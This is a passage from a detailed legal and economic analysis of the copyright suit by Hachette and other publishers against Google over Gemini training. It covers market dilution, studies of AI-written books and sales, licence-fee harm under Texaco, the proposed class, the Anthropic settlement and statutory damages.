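Judge William Alsup had dismissed the same concern in *Bartz*. As Fenwick explains, Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to "an explosion of competing works". He thought the Copyright Act did not protect authors from that kind of competition.

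As the comparison suggests, Turow would have no claim against a teacher who used *Presumed Innocent* in a writing class, or against the pupils, just because the class might help create his future rivals. But a writing class might produce one novelist in 20 years, and she would need months to write each book. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because one person with a language model could produce countless books with very little effort.

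Scale explains why the harm from AI might be larger, but not why the law should count it. Chhabria answered that indirect competition has always counted in principle but has usually been too slight to matter. That may be hard to reconcile with the Google Books decision, in which the Second Circuit disregarded sales that were lost because readers had found an unprotected fact. Google can argue that courts should also disregard sales lost when a reader chooses another book for its unprotected style.

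### The Copyright Office and the dispute since 2025

The US Copyright Office had already endorsed the dilution theory in its report on AI training, while admitting that it was "uncharted territory". It made the plausible prediction that if thousands of AI-written romances go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones used in training and have more trouble finding them. It added that AI imitations of an author's style can also harm the market. The Office relied on the statute's broad wording, which covers a work's "value" as well as its potential market.

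Many copyright scholars disagree. In a 2024 article that Chhabria cited and rejected, Matthew Sag argued that losses caused by a model's output should count only if the output itself infringes. A group of law professors supported Meta on the same ground, and the Justice Department has since taken a similar view.

The dilution theory is now a major issue in the New York litigation against OpenAI. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) counts 56 briefs from outside groups and reports that at least 44 discuss dilution. Kang writes for Authors Alliance, which filed one of the briefs against the theory. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that Julia Quinn has no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market, even if readers buy them instead of her *Bridgerton* novels. Authors Alliance warned that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the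 technology that prompted it". If large numbers of lawful competitors can defeat a fair use defence, a publisher might try the same argument against a future writing tool unrelated to language models.

On the other side, entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would make genre novelists worry about losing Amazon sales. The prediction suggests people at AI companies foresaw the problem, but it does not measure any loss.

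Music publishers have raised dilution in *Concord v. Anthropic*. According to Complete Music Update (2026), Anthropic replied by quoting Universal Music's statement to investors that AI royalty dilution was not a material issue for its revenue. Google could search the financial statements of the publishers suing it for similar statements. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* listed a fair use hearing for 21 October 2026 before Judge Eumi Lee, who is also hearing the older California case against Google. Her view of dilution would matter more if the Gemini suit moved to her court.

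The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross Intelligence offers less guidance on this point because Thomson Reuters could show ordinary market substitution by a direct rival.

### Whether readers prefer AI imitations

The complaint about Lomax's voice assumes that a model can imitate a writer well enough to attract readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), using the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate the authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts from each author.

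The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors, training it further on one author's complete works each time. The 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios, which can make readers' preferences look stronger than they are. If readers choose the AI passage with probability *p*, the odds ratio in this study is (*p*/(1 − *p*))². The largest ratio, 16.65, means readers chose the AI passage about 80% of the time. The table converts all the ratios to percentages this way.

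| Model | Readers | Chose AI for style | Chose AI for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, prompted | Trained writers | 29% | 27% |
| Three models, prompted | General readers | 51% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | General readers | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning a model and generating enough text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, before any human editing. The trained writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The researchers also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones.

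These results are good evidence that AI can produce short passages people like, but weaker evidence that it can take an established author's readers. The human passages were written by imitators, so nobody compared a model with Atwood or Rushdie themselves. Readers also did not see an author's name or a price, which both affect what people buy. Chhabria expected famous authors to lose little because their fans want books by them in particular. The researchers suggest he was too optimistic, but a blind test does not measure that loyalty.

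The results for Gemini are modest, because the researchers tested an old version and only by prompting it. The plaintiffs' examples also come from prompts, not from a model fine-tuned on Lomax or Turow. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider the fair use argument stronger for general-purpose models than for those fine-tuned on one author, because general-purpose models have many uses that do not threaten that author's market. They propose, as one solution, allowing training on copyrighted books if the developer stops the model from imitating individual authors, except in parody.

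### How many AI-written books there are

There is strong evidence that AI has increased the number of books on sale. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) uses Amazon data to study releases before and after language models became widely available. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary by NBER, the economic research organisation that published the paper, reports that monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to roughly 300,000 in late 2025. Monthly releases were already rising before ChatGPT, from 80,000 to 100,000 in 2020, so AI may not explain all of the growth.

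Using AI-detection software, Reimers and Waldfogel found that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. That count may include books in which AI wrote only a few passages. The estimate also depends on the software's accuracy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' reviews, warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. In the experiment on imitated styles, the detector Pangram caught 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones.

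The Gemini plaintiffs say a 2026 study of hundreds of titles in "Success", a category of self-help books on Amazon, found that AI had probably written about three-quarters of them. They also say that hundreds of supposed authors had published many of these books within a short period. The study, as they describe it, covers only that category and does not show how many copies the AI books sold. None of the 17 sample works is a self-help book, so even a collapse in the self-help market would not show harm to those works.

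AI-written books have reached traditional publishers too. Hachette itself cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found that AI had written much of it.

None of these counts shows which company's model produced the books. The evidence is about AI in general, except for the few posts in which people say they used Gemini.

### Whether human authors earn less

There is less evidence on earnings. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 14,419 self-published genre-fiction books released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and matched the results to daily sales. They classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of its passages.

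Those books made up 20% of the sample but earned only 11.3% of the revenue in roughly the first three months after release. But their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one took in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in a year.

The number of books making sales each quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, but their combined revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so average revenue per selling book fell by more than half (8.9 ÷ 19.2 ≈ 0.46). This figure probably exaggerates dilution, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Every book on sale in the first quarter was new, but by 2026 many in the sample were years old, and older books usually sell fewer copies.

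For a better comparison, the researchers counted each book's revenue from its pre-orders to 90 days after release. On that measure, books released in 2025 earned less on average than those released in 2023 in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, revenue per book fell in seven of the eight, so the decline was not just a result of weak AI books pulling down the average.

Something other than AI could still have caused it, such as growth in the number of human-written books or a change in readers' tastes. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue against a general slump because the one exception, a group covering fantasy, the supernatural and horror, was also where AI had spread latest and least. Human-written books there earned 35% more. But sales in that one group could have grown for unrelated reasons. Science fiction fits the pattern less well, since it was among the genres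 where AI books gained top positions fastest, yet its average revenue rose by 4%. The researchers describe their comparisons as associational, meaning they do not prove cause and effect.

The sample also limits what the study can show about the Gemini plaintiffs. Almost all the books were self-published, so the study does not measure sales of Hachette's novels, and the sample contains no textbooks, travel guides or journal articles. The sales data came from one of the "Big Five" trade publishers, a group that includes Hachette. Google would probably ask how the publisher collected the data, although the source does not make the numbers wrong.

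Other economic research suggests that dilution can have benefits as well as harms. Reimers and Waldfogel found that books containing AI text were of lower quality, measured by how much people used them, but attributed most of the gap to differences between authors who chose to use AI and those who didn't. They also estimated that AI books increased consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond the price they pay, by 7% in 2025. Goldberg and Lam (2025) designed a study to isolate AI's effect on a market for creative goods and found that AI work crowded out human work while increasing quality and variety. A judge may consider public benefits as well as authors' losses, and Chhabria thought the most relevant benefits were those involving new expression.

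### Whether training on protected books caused the loss

Even if AI books reduce authors' earnings, that does not show that Google's copying was responsible. In their sales study, Chakrabarty and colleagues compared genres and periods with more AI books to those with fewer. They did not compare models trained on protected books with models trained without them, as Chhabria's test requires.

The researchers looked for rare phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases covered 45.0% of the text of the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, against 37.7% for the 50 top-earning books without any. This fits the idea that AI recombines language from existing books. But the phrases were also common in the human-written bestsellers, and the researchers say their measure cannot establish copying from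 any specific title.

The experiment on imitated styles comes closer to testing cause and effect, because readers liked the AI passages much more after the researchers trained a model on an author's books. The Gemini plaintiffs seem to have this experiment in mind when they say that readers prefer the output of models trained on copyrighted books. But according to the researchers, developers had also trained the general models on millions of copyrighted works. The experiment therefore shows the value of extra training on one author, but not how well a model would write without any protected books.

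The plaintiffs' best evidence on this point is Google's alleged finding about public domain books, but a model that scores lower on benchmarks might still write an equally good seaside mystery. A more useful experiment would be to train two models that differ only in whether they were trained on protected books, have both write mysteries, and ask readers which they would buy. Google may already have models that would work for part of this test, and the plaintiffs could ask for the results during discovery.

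The plaintiffs may not need to trace every AI-written book to Gemini. Under *Campbell*, courts consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so losses caused by several companies' models could be relevant. But Chhabria also wanted evidence about Llama, "and not just any LLM". If Preska took the same approach, the plaintiffs could not rely on general figures about Amazon without also proving that people use, or soon will use, Gemini to write competing books.

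### Thrillers, textbooks, travel guides and journal articles

Dilution is likely to harm some of the plaintiffs' works much more than others. Turow has sold more than 40 million books, and many of his readers look for his name. A little-known thriller writer is more exposed, because a reader who wants any courtroom mystery may choose whichever one Amazon lists first. Chhabria thought Agatha Christie's sales were safe but that AI books might stop "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed. In the sales study, mysteries, thrillers and crime was among the categories where AI books gained top positions fastest. Hachette could therefore have a better claim for its newer novelists than for Turow.

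Textbooks have some protection from AI-written competitors because students rarely choose them. If a lecturer assigns Mankiw's *Principles of Economics*, students buy it no matter how many AI-written introductions are on Amazon. AI-written textbooks would do serious damage only if lecturers, who care about accuracy and reputation, assigned them. Study aids are easier to replace because students choose many of those themselves.

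Travel guides are far more vulnerable. They were already a key niche for AI-generated titles on Amazon by August 2023, according to Axios' *AI-generated books are infiltrating online bookstores* (2023). Someone planning a weekend away may be satisfied with opening times, a list of trails and a warning about crowds. Copyright does not protect that information, so Google could argue that many of the lost sales should not count. Hachette would reply that Moon's authors sell their personal judgement about where to go, which is harder to get from Gemini than facts such as the length of a trail.

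Journal articles seem the least suited to a dilution claim. A doctor looking for a result on liver tumours needs a particular study with real data, and invented articles would not replace it. Universities also buy access to whole collections instead of choosing among cheap alternatives one article at a time. Large amounts of fake research could make genuine work harder to find and damage trust in it, but Elsevier would need evidence that this had led customers to cancel subscriptions.

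## Whether lost licence fees count as harm

In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Google LLC*, the plaintiffs also claim that they lost licence fees because Google took for free what other AI companies pay for. This argument could survive even if a court refused to consider Gemini's output, because the alleged loss does not depend on it. But judges disagree about whether unpaid training fees are a harm that copyright law recognises.

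### The circularity objection

A judge who counts lost licence fees as harm while still deciding whether training is fair use has already assumed that it isn't. Suppose a publisher would have charged Google $5,000 to train on a novel. The publisher was entitled to that money only if training is not fair use, because otherwise Google didn't need permission.

The same problem arises in every fair use case, because a copyright owner can always say it would have charged a fee. A novelist could offer to sell reviewers the right to quote her, but a reviewer who quotes a paragraph without paying has not damaged the market for the novel. The U.S. Copyright Office therefore says courts should count only lost fees from licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". That test comes from *Texaco*, the Second Circuit's 1994 decision about photocopied journal articles.

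### How *Texaco* dealt with the objection

Eighty-three publishers sued Texaco over articles that its 400 to 500 research scientists photocopied. The caption of the trial court's ruling, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, 1992), lists an Elsevier company among the publishers. To avoid examining every scientist's files, both sides agreed to pick one scientist at random. The man they picked had never used five of the eight articles at issue, Judge Newman wrote in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (1994).

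Journal publishers had set up the Copyright Clearance Center in 1977 to sell companies permission to photocopy. It later offered a blanket licence that, for an annual fee, allowed unlimited copying from the journals it covered. Neither side had much evidence about lost subscriptions, so Newman relied mainly on the licence fees that Texaco had not paid. He answered the circularity objection by saying that the reasoning is circular only if the chance to pay settles the fair use question by itself. If owners have created a workable way to pay, a court can count the lost fees as harm and weigh them with the other considerations.

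Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, pointing out that a market for photocopying licences would not develop until courts rejected fair use, yet the majority was using that market as a reason to reject fair use. The Center's licences covered only about 30% of academic journal publishers, and he doubted that this amounted to a normal market.

Later events partly support him. The Center had about 500 subscribers in 1990 and 3,500 for the blanket licence alone by 1993, the year after the trial court ruled against Texaco. Companies seem to have bought licences because a judge had said they needed them. But the growth also suggests that a licensing system with large gaps can expand quickly once buyers have a reason to use it, which helps the Gemini plaintiffs.

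### Why the choice of court matters

Both California judges who ruled on training language models in 2025 refused to count lost training fees as harm. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but said the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to control it. Judge Chhabria agreed in *Kadrey*, although he was far more worried than Alsup about AI-written books. He reasoned that if lost fees for a transformative use counted as harm, the fourth fair use factor would favour the copyright owner in every case.

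*Texaco* binds Judge Preska but would not bind a judge in California, so the plaintiffs have a better chance of getting their lost fees counted if the suit stays in New York. This advantage is limited because Texaco's copying was not transformative.

The Second Circuit has refused to count lost licence fees as harm when a use had a clearly different purpose. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher printed small reproductions of seven concert posters in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead, after failing to agree a price with the owner. The court found that the book used the posters as historical evidence, which made the use transformative, and held that the owner could not claim lost fees for such a use, even though the publisher had paid other owners for images in the same book.

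*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) falls between the two. The court thought the searchable archive of television broadcasts was somewhat transformative, but still counted the licence fees Fox had lost. It took the service's commercial success as a sign that businesses would pay for such access. Judge Preska could follow *TVEyes* and count the fees if she found training only modestly transformative, but *Bill Graham* would support excluding them if she found it as transformative as Alsup and Chhabria did. The licence argument is therefore unlikely to win the case for the plaintiffs if they lose badly on the first factor, but it could decide a close case.

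At least one judge outside New York has taken a different approach from the California courts. When Judge Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence in February 2025, he counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, but he had already found that Ross's use was not transformative.

### What publishers have been paid

Academic publishers were among the first to sell books and articles for AI training. By August 2024, Wiley expected to earn $44 million from AI rights deals, and it confirmed that its authors could not opt out. It later reported about $40 million of AI licensing revenue for the financial year ending in April 2025. Taylor & Francis also licensed academic work to AI companies, and its parent company expected more than $75 million from such deals in 2024.

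A HarperCollins deal that became public in November 2024 set a price of $5,000 per title for a three-year licence to selected non-fiction books, split equally between author and publisher. HarperCollins included a book only if its author agreed. The buyer was reportedly Microsoft.

These deals show that a market exists, but they are weaker evidence of what a particular work is worth. Wiley's total covers a large catalogue, and HarperCollins's flat fee was the same for a bestseller as for a book that hardly anyone buys. Anthropic paid the roughly $3,100 per book in the *Bartz* settlement to settle claims over pirated copies, so that figure is not a licence price.

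By July 2026, the plaintiffs were describing training licences as routine, and they cited Microsoft's plan for a marketplace where publishers could set the terms for using their work. But in describing the market, they name no training licence that any of them has sold and give no figure for the fees they say they lost. Google will presumably ask about both. A publisher that had turned down every offer would find it harder to show a lost fee, though it could argue it was entitled to wait for better terms.

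### Google's licences and the French fine

The plaintiffs say Google licenses training material for Gemini from the Associated Press, Reddit and Shutterstock, and is in talks with at least 20 more news publishers. If so, Google would have difficulty arguing that nobody pays for training data. Reddit's agreement is reportedly worth about $60 million a year. Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing across all its customers in 2023.

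None of the three sells novels, textbooks or academic journals. The agreements may also cover more than permission to copy. When the Associated Press announced its deal in January 2025, it described a feed for the Gemini app of current news, which older training data cannot provide. Google says it pays for access to material and its delivery, and a live feed fits that description. Under *Bill Graham*, paying some owners is not an admission that the law requires payment, so the licences are better evidence that a market exists than that Google thought it needed permission.

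The plaintiffs also cite a €250 million fine in France, saying Google broke commitments it made in 2022 to stop training Gemini on news publishers' content without permission or payment. This overstates what happened, because Google made the commitments before it released Bard, and they covered how it would negotiate with publishers over displaying their news. The French competition authority imposed the fine in March 2024 for several breaches of those commitments. It found that Google had trained Bard on the publishers' content without telling them, but left open whether French law entitled them to payment for that use. The decision supports the complaint about secrecy more than the claim for fees.

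### Whether Google could have licensed millions of works

AI companies told the U.S. Copyright Office that licences could never supply the quantity and variety of text they need. Anthropic said a general duty to license would make most works unavailable, because nobody actively manages the rights in them. The argument is convincing for much of the web. An old restaurant review might be worth a fraction of a cent to a developer, and finding its author could cost many times that. In *White v. West Publishing* (2014), a judge in the New York court found no market for licensing lawyers' court filings, because arranging the licences would have cost too much.

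Books and journal articles are easier to license. The proposed class covers only registered works with standard identifiers, so there is at least a record to start from when looking for the owner. Elsevier could license a huge archive in a single agreement, and Google already had contracts with the publishers that supplied its ebook shop. The Office thought direct licensing was most promising for companies like these, which have large catalogues of high-quality, easily identified work.

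Licensing novels is more complicated because an author may have sold a publisher the print and ebook rights but kept the right to license AI training. HarperCollins asked its authors one by one for permission. For a Hachette novel, Google might have had to negotiate with both the publisher and the novelist, or work out from an old contract which of them to pay.

Collective licensing can reduce this work because one organisation represents many owners, sells a single licence and divides the money among them. The Copyright Clearance Center launched a collective licence for AI in July 2024, but it was meant for companies' internal use and so may not have covered a public chatbot. A platform called Created by Humans negotiates licences for authors who sign up. Such opt-in schemes respect an author's right to refuse but leave out everyone who has not joined.

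Extended collective licensing tries to fill that gap by letting an organisation license non-members' works too, usually unless they opt out. AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that the Office preferred voluntary deals but suggested considering this approach where those prove unworkable. This approach would suit Google's need for a large number of works but weaken the control the Gemini plaintiffs say they want.

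The cost of licences is a less persuasive objection from Google than from a small developer. At HarperCollins's price, a three-year licence for a million books would cost $5 billion, or about $1.7 billion a year. Alphabet took in $100 billion in one quarter of 2025. The real price could be very different, because the value of one more book to a model is hard to measure. Meta argued in *Kadrey* that no single text made a material difference to its model's performance. Even if that is true, books can be valuable as a group, and the plaintiffs say Google's documents show that they were. A collective licence suits books that are valuable as a group better than a million separate negotiations would.

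Google would not necessarily win by showing that it could not have licensed everything. In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees even though the Copyright Clearance Center's licences had large gaps. The Copyright Office takes a similar view and would consider each market separately. It thinks unlicensed copying should count against a developer where licences are available to meet the developer's needs, but that there is no working market to harm where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable. On that approach, Elsevier has the best claim among the plaintiffs, because it controls a large archive in a field where publishers already sell training licences. Turow and Hachette would have to prove more about the market for fiction.

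### Whether each copy displaced a sale

The plaintiffs also make a simpler claim, that Google should at least have bought the books it copied. Judge Alsup accepted a version of this in *Bartz*, where he thought each pirated book in Anthropic's library had displaced a purchase. The U.S. Copyright Office likewise says that building a training library from pirated collections harms the market for access to those works.

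The claim applies better to scraped pirate copies than to files that publishers had already supplied, and the sums are small. Buying a million books at $20 each would have cost $20 million, less than half of what Wiley alone expected from its AI deals.

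## The proposed class and the money at stake

Statutory damages do not depend on what anyone lost, so a court could order Google to pay far more than it would have spent buying a million books. The total would depend on how many works are in the case. Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs list 17, for which the highest possible award for infringement is $2.55 million. They could add more of their own titles, but only a class action would bring in works owned by others.

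### Which works the class covers

The proposed class consists of people and companies with rights in works that Google copied without permission, whether from its own services, from web scrapes or during training. Each work needs a standard identifier. A book needs an ISBN, which identifies the edition. A journal article needs either a DOI, which identifies the article, or an ISSN, which identifies the journal.

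The owner must also have registered the copyright with the US Copyright Office by one of two deadlines:

- within three months of publication, or
- within five years of publication and before Google copied the work.

A novel published in June 2018 and registered in March 2022 is in the class if Google first copied it in 2023 but not if Google first copied it in 2021. The plaintiffs don't know when Google copied particular works, so for many books nobody outside the company can yet apply this test. A literal reading of the class definition would also exclude a book that Google scanned for its search tool in 2010 and the publisher registered in 2011, even though the scan was lawful and had nothing to do with Gemini.

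Authors and publishers can both belong to the class for the same book. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that a publisher with an exclusive licence is the "legal" owner of the rights it holds, while an author who receives royalties is the "beneficial" owner. A writer who sold every right for a flat fee would usually be neither kind of owner.

The proposed class leaves out news stories, blog posts and unregistered books. Unlike the class in the Anthropic case, it also leaves out books that have only an ASIN (Amazon's product number), as many self-published Kindle books do. Government bodies and anyone who has already given up their claims against Google cannot join.

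### Why registration matters

An American author owns the copyright in a book as soon as she writes it, but a court can award statutory damages and legal fees only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Without statutory damages, she would have to prove what the copying cost her or how much Google earned from it. That would be very hard for one book among millions, and a court could not easily calculate these amounts for a whole class.

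The five-year limit makes ownership easier to prove. Courts presume that a registration certificate is accurate if the owner obtained it within five years of publication, so the plaintiffs would not have to start by proving the facts in every certificate, though Google could still try to rebut them.

These conditions can make a class much smaller. Anthropic downloaded about seven million copies of books from pirate libraries, but only 482,460 works qualified for its settlement, roughly one for every 15 copies. Duplicates probably explain part of the difference. Several Italian publishers were among those who unsuccessfully asked the court to widen the class or its list of works. Google may likewise have copied millions of works, of which only a fraction qualify.

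The registration requirement could exclude even more journal articles than books. A journal publisher may put out thousands of articles a year, each worth little on its own, so it has less reason than a book publisher to pay to register every one. It can register a whole issue instead, but that covers only the articles whose copyright the publisher fully owns, and some researchers keep their copyright and grant the publisher a licence. The plaintiffs do not estimate how many articles would qualify.

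Registering journals by the issue could also reduce the award. The Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the Second Circuit allowed one award for each album, not one for each song. If a court treated a journal issue with 20 articles the same way, the minimum award would be $750 instead of $15,000. Elsevier has a good answer to this. The same court later approved separate awards for songs that record companies had also released individually, and Elsevier distributes its articles individually through ScienceDirect.

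The claim about missing copyright notices does not generally require registration, but the plaintiffs propose the same class for all four counts. Owners of unregistered works would therefore have to bring that claim themselves.

### What a judge must find

The plaintiffs have to support their request for a class with evidence. They should have little trouble showing that there are too many owners for each to sue separately and that the owners share some legal questions. To seek damages as a class, they must also show that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones. Whether Google downloaded a particular web archive has the same answer for every owner, but whether a publisher's contract allowed Google to use its ebooks may have to be decided contract by contract.

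Courts have historically been sceptical of class actions over intellectual property, according to White & Case's *The sleeping bear of AI litigation is starting to wake up* (2025). Judge Alsup nonetheless certified a class in the authors' suit against Anthropic, though only for the piracy, not for training. In his *Order on Class Certification* for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that it would be "straightforward to prove the classwide wrong done". Anthropic had downloaded files from known pirate libraries, and information about those files helped the lawyers match them to registrations.

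The Gemini plaintiffs want a much more ambitious class, a single one covering copying from Google's services, copying from the web and training. They say the members can be identified from Google's records, but Google's lawyer has told the judge in the California case that the company kept no list of the individual works it used. Google must know which ebooks it sells, but the plaintiffs also need to show which of those it copied for Gemini. Fair use could divide the class too, since a court might excuse training on medical articles but not on novels.

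Judge Eumi Lee has been considering similar problems in California. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee instructs Plaintiffs in AI copyright suit v. Google* (2026) reports that she told the authors and artists suing Google there to state precisely which classes they wanted, because their definitions had shifted. At the February 2026 hearing, she questioned whether she could sort potentially thousands of owners into workable classes, according to Bloomberg Law. Google argued that a class action would be overbroad.

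The judge could certify a narrower version of the proposed Gemini class, perhaps limited to publishers that supplied ebooks on the same standard contract. The judge could also certify a class only for an injunction, which would not require the plaintiffs to show that shared questions outweigh individual ones. If the judge refused any class, large publishers could still sue over thousands of their own titles, but an author with two or three books would probably find a lawsuit too expensive.

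### The Anthropic settlement

Certification put great pressure on Anthropic, which faced a December 2025 trial over hundreds of thousands of works, with possible damages of up to $150,000 for each. JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025) reports that Alsup refused to let the size of those damages prevent certification. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review his decision but agreed to settle in August 2025, before the court acted.

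Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work, four times the usual statutory minimum. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 works, or 91.3%. Owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out by the deadline. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since sued, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

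The judge cut the lawyers' fee from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.6 million, which left more for the owners. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that owners would receive $3,127 for each claimed work after fees and costs. That is slightly more than $1.5 billion divided by the number of eligible works, because the owners who filed claims also share the money for works nobody claimed.

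The administrator scheduled Anthropic's first instalment, about $2,204 per work or roughly 70% of the total, for the week of 23 November 2026. Anthropic owed the rest within 30 days of its stock market flotation, which took place that month. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that law firms that had received none of the fee award appealed. A class member also appealed, objecting to the exclusion of unregistered books and the size of the payments.

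In return for the money, members gave up their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over Claude's output and anything Anthropic did later. Owners of unlisted books gave up no claims. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files and said it had not used them to train any model it had released commercially. The settlement released only claims against Anthropic, so members can still sue Google.

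The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that Anthropic's payment per work was about ten times the maximum per book in Google's proposed settlement over library scans. A judge rejected Google's settlement in 2011, partly because it gave up owners' future claims. A Gemini settlement that bought permission for future training from the whole class could meet the same objection.

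### Authors and publishers in one class

Authors and publishers both want to prove that Google infringed, but they may disagree about how to divide the money. The Anthropic settlement set a default split of half each for trade and university press books, but an author or publisher could reject it if their contract set a different one. Authors who had recovered their rights or self-published could claim the whole payment. Textbooks had no default because educational publishers' contracts have no standard split. A court-appointed special master decides any disputes the parties cannot settle.

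The equal split angered many authors. Bloomsbury announced that the settlement covered 14,087 of its titles, which at $1,500 each would bring the publisher about $21 million. One writer complained that a publisher had cost her the payments for three of her books by failing to register them, and would still take half the money for the two it had registered. Macmillan offered to compensate authors whose books it had failed to register.

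The disagreements also delayed payments. *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) reported that lawyers for the class limited the first round to works "where all rightsholders are in agreement". The administrator gave owners 60 days instead of 30 to resolve their differences.

Conflicts like these matter to certification because the named plaintiffs must represent the whole class fairly. In January 2026, Hachette and Cengage asked to join the California case, *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. Their trade association said they were especially well placed to help with the legal and factual questions. Later that month, Google argued that the two publishers should not "hijack" the authors' class action, in part because adding publishers would complicate relations within the class. In the Gemini suit, the plaintiffs call the publisher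 "a guardian of an author's rights" and say they have no interests opposed to those of other class members.

That goes too far, given the disagreement over how to share the Anthropic money. But such a disagreement need not prevent a class if all its members benefit from proving infringement and a neutral person can divide the award. The Anthropic class included both authors and publishers, although authors and their companies were its only representatives. In the Gemini suit, three of the five named plaintiffs are publishers, and the only individual author is a bestselling novelist.

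On 28 September 2026, seven textbook authors, including the finance professor Zvi Bodie, asked to join the California case and lead a separate subclass, which is a smaller group within the class that has its own representatives. Both sides opposed this on 19 October, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026). The plaintiffs' lead lawyers did not object to the seven filing their own complaint, but they said that the request to lead a subclass came too late, that the proposed books class already included textbook authors and that nobody had shown a conflict.

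Google called the request "too little, too late". It also said the authors' points about textbooks supported its view that ownership, licensing and damages must be proved separately for each work. Judge Lee has set a hearing for 6 January 2027. Her decision will not bind Judge Preska, but Google could make the same argument in New York, where the named plaintiffs include Cengage but no textbook authors.

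### What a million works could cost

Statutory damages for ordinary infringement range from $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. The owner receives one award per work, however many times Google copied it. If Google copied *Presumed Innocent* from an ebook file, from a web scrape and again for each new model, Turow's company and any publisher with rights in the book would therefore have to share one award.

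The plaintiffs say Google's staff warned of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars ("$10Bs-$100Bs") in potential fines for using publishers' files from Google Play Books. The table shows what a million works would cost at each of four rates, and how many works it would take to reach $10 billion and $100 billion. The Anthropic rate is $1.5 billion divided by all 482,460 works.

| Rate | Per work | Cost of one million works | Works needed for $10 billion | Works needed for $100 billion |
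|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $750 million | 13.3 million | 133 million |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,109 | $3.1 billion | 3.2 million | 32 million |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $30 billion | 333,000 | 3.3 million |
| Wilful maximum | $150,000 | $150 billion | 67,000 | 667,000 |

At the minimum award per work, even $10 billion would require about 28 times as many works as the Anthropic settlement covered. Whoever wrote the warning probably assumed much higher awards or included other costs. The estimate therefore gives little indication of how many books Google used, since $10 billion could cover anywhere from 67,000 to 13 million works.

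Removing copyright notices carries separate damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. One violation for each of a million works would add between $2.5 billion and $25 billion. The plaintiffs say each removal and each later use of the altered text is a separate violation, which could make the total far higher.

Google is unlikely to pay close to the wilful maximum. At that rate, the works on Anthropic's list would have cost $72 billion, and Anthropic settled for about 2% of that. Even Anthropic's settlement rate may be too high for much of the Gemini case, because Anthropic was paying to avoid a trial over deliberate piracy, while Google received many of its files from publishers. The alleged internal warnings could raise the amount for the Play Books files, because the warnings would be evidence that Google knew the risk.

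A very large verdict might not be upheld. Martínez-Olguín rejected complaints that $3,000 was too little partly because courts have questioned whether enormous statutory awards to a class violate due process. In *Parker v. Time Warner* (2003), the Second Circuit suggested that a court could reduce such an award instead of refusing to certify the class.

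## The earlier California case and the dispute over which court decides

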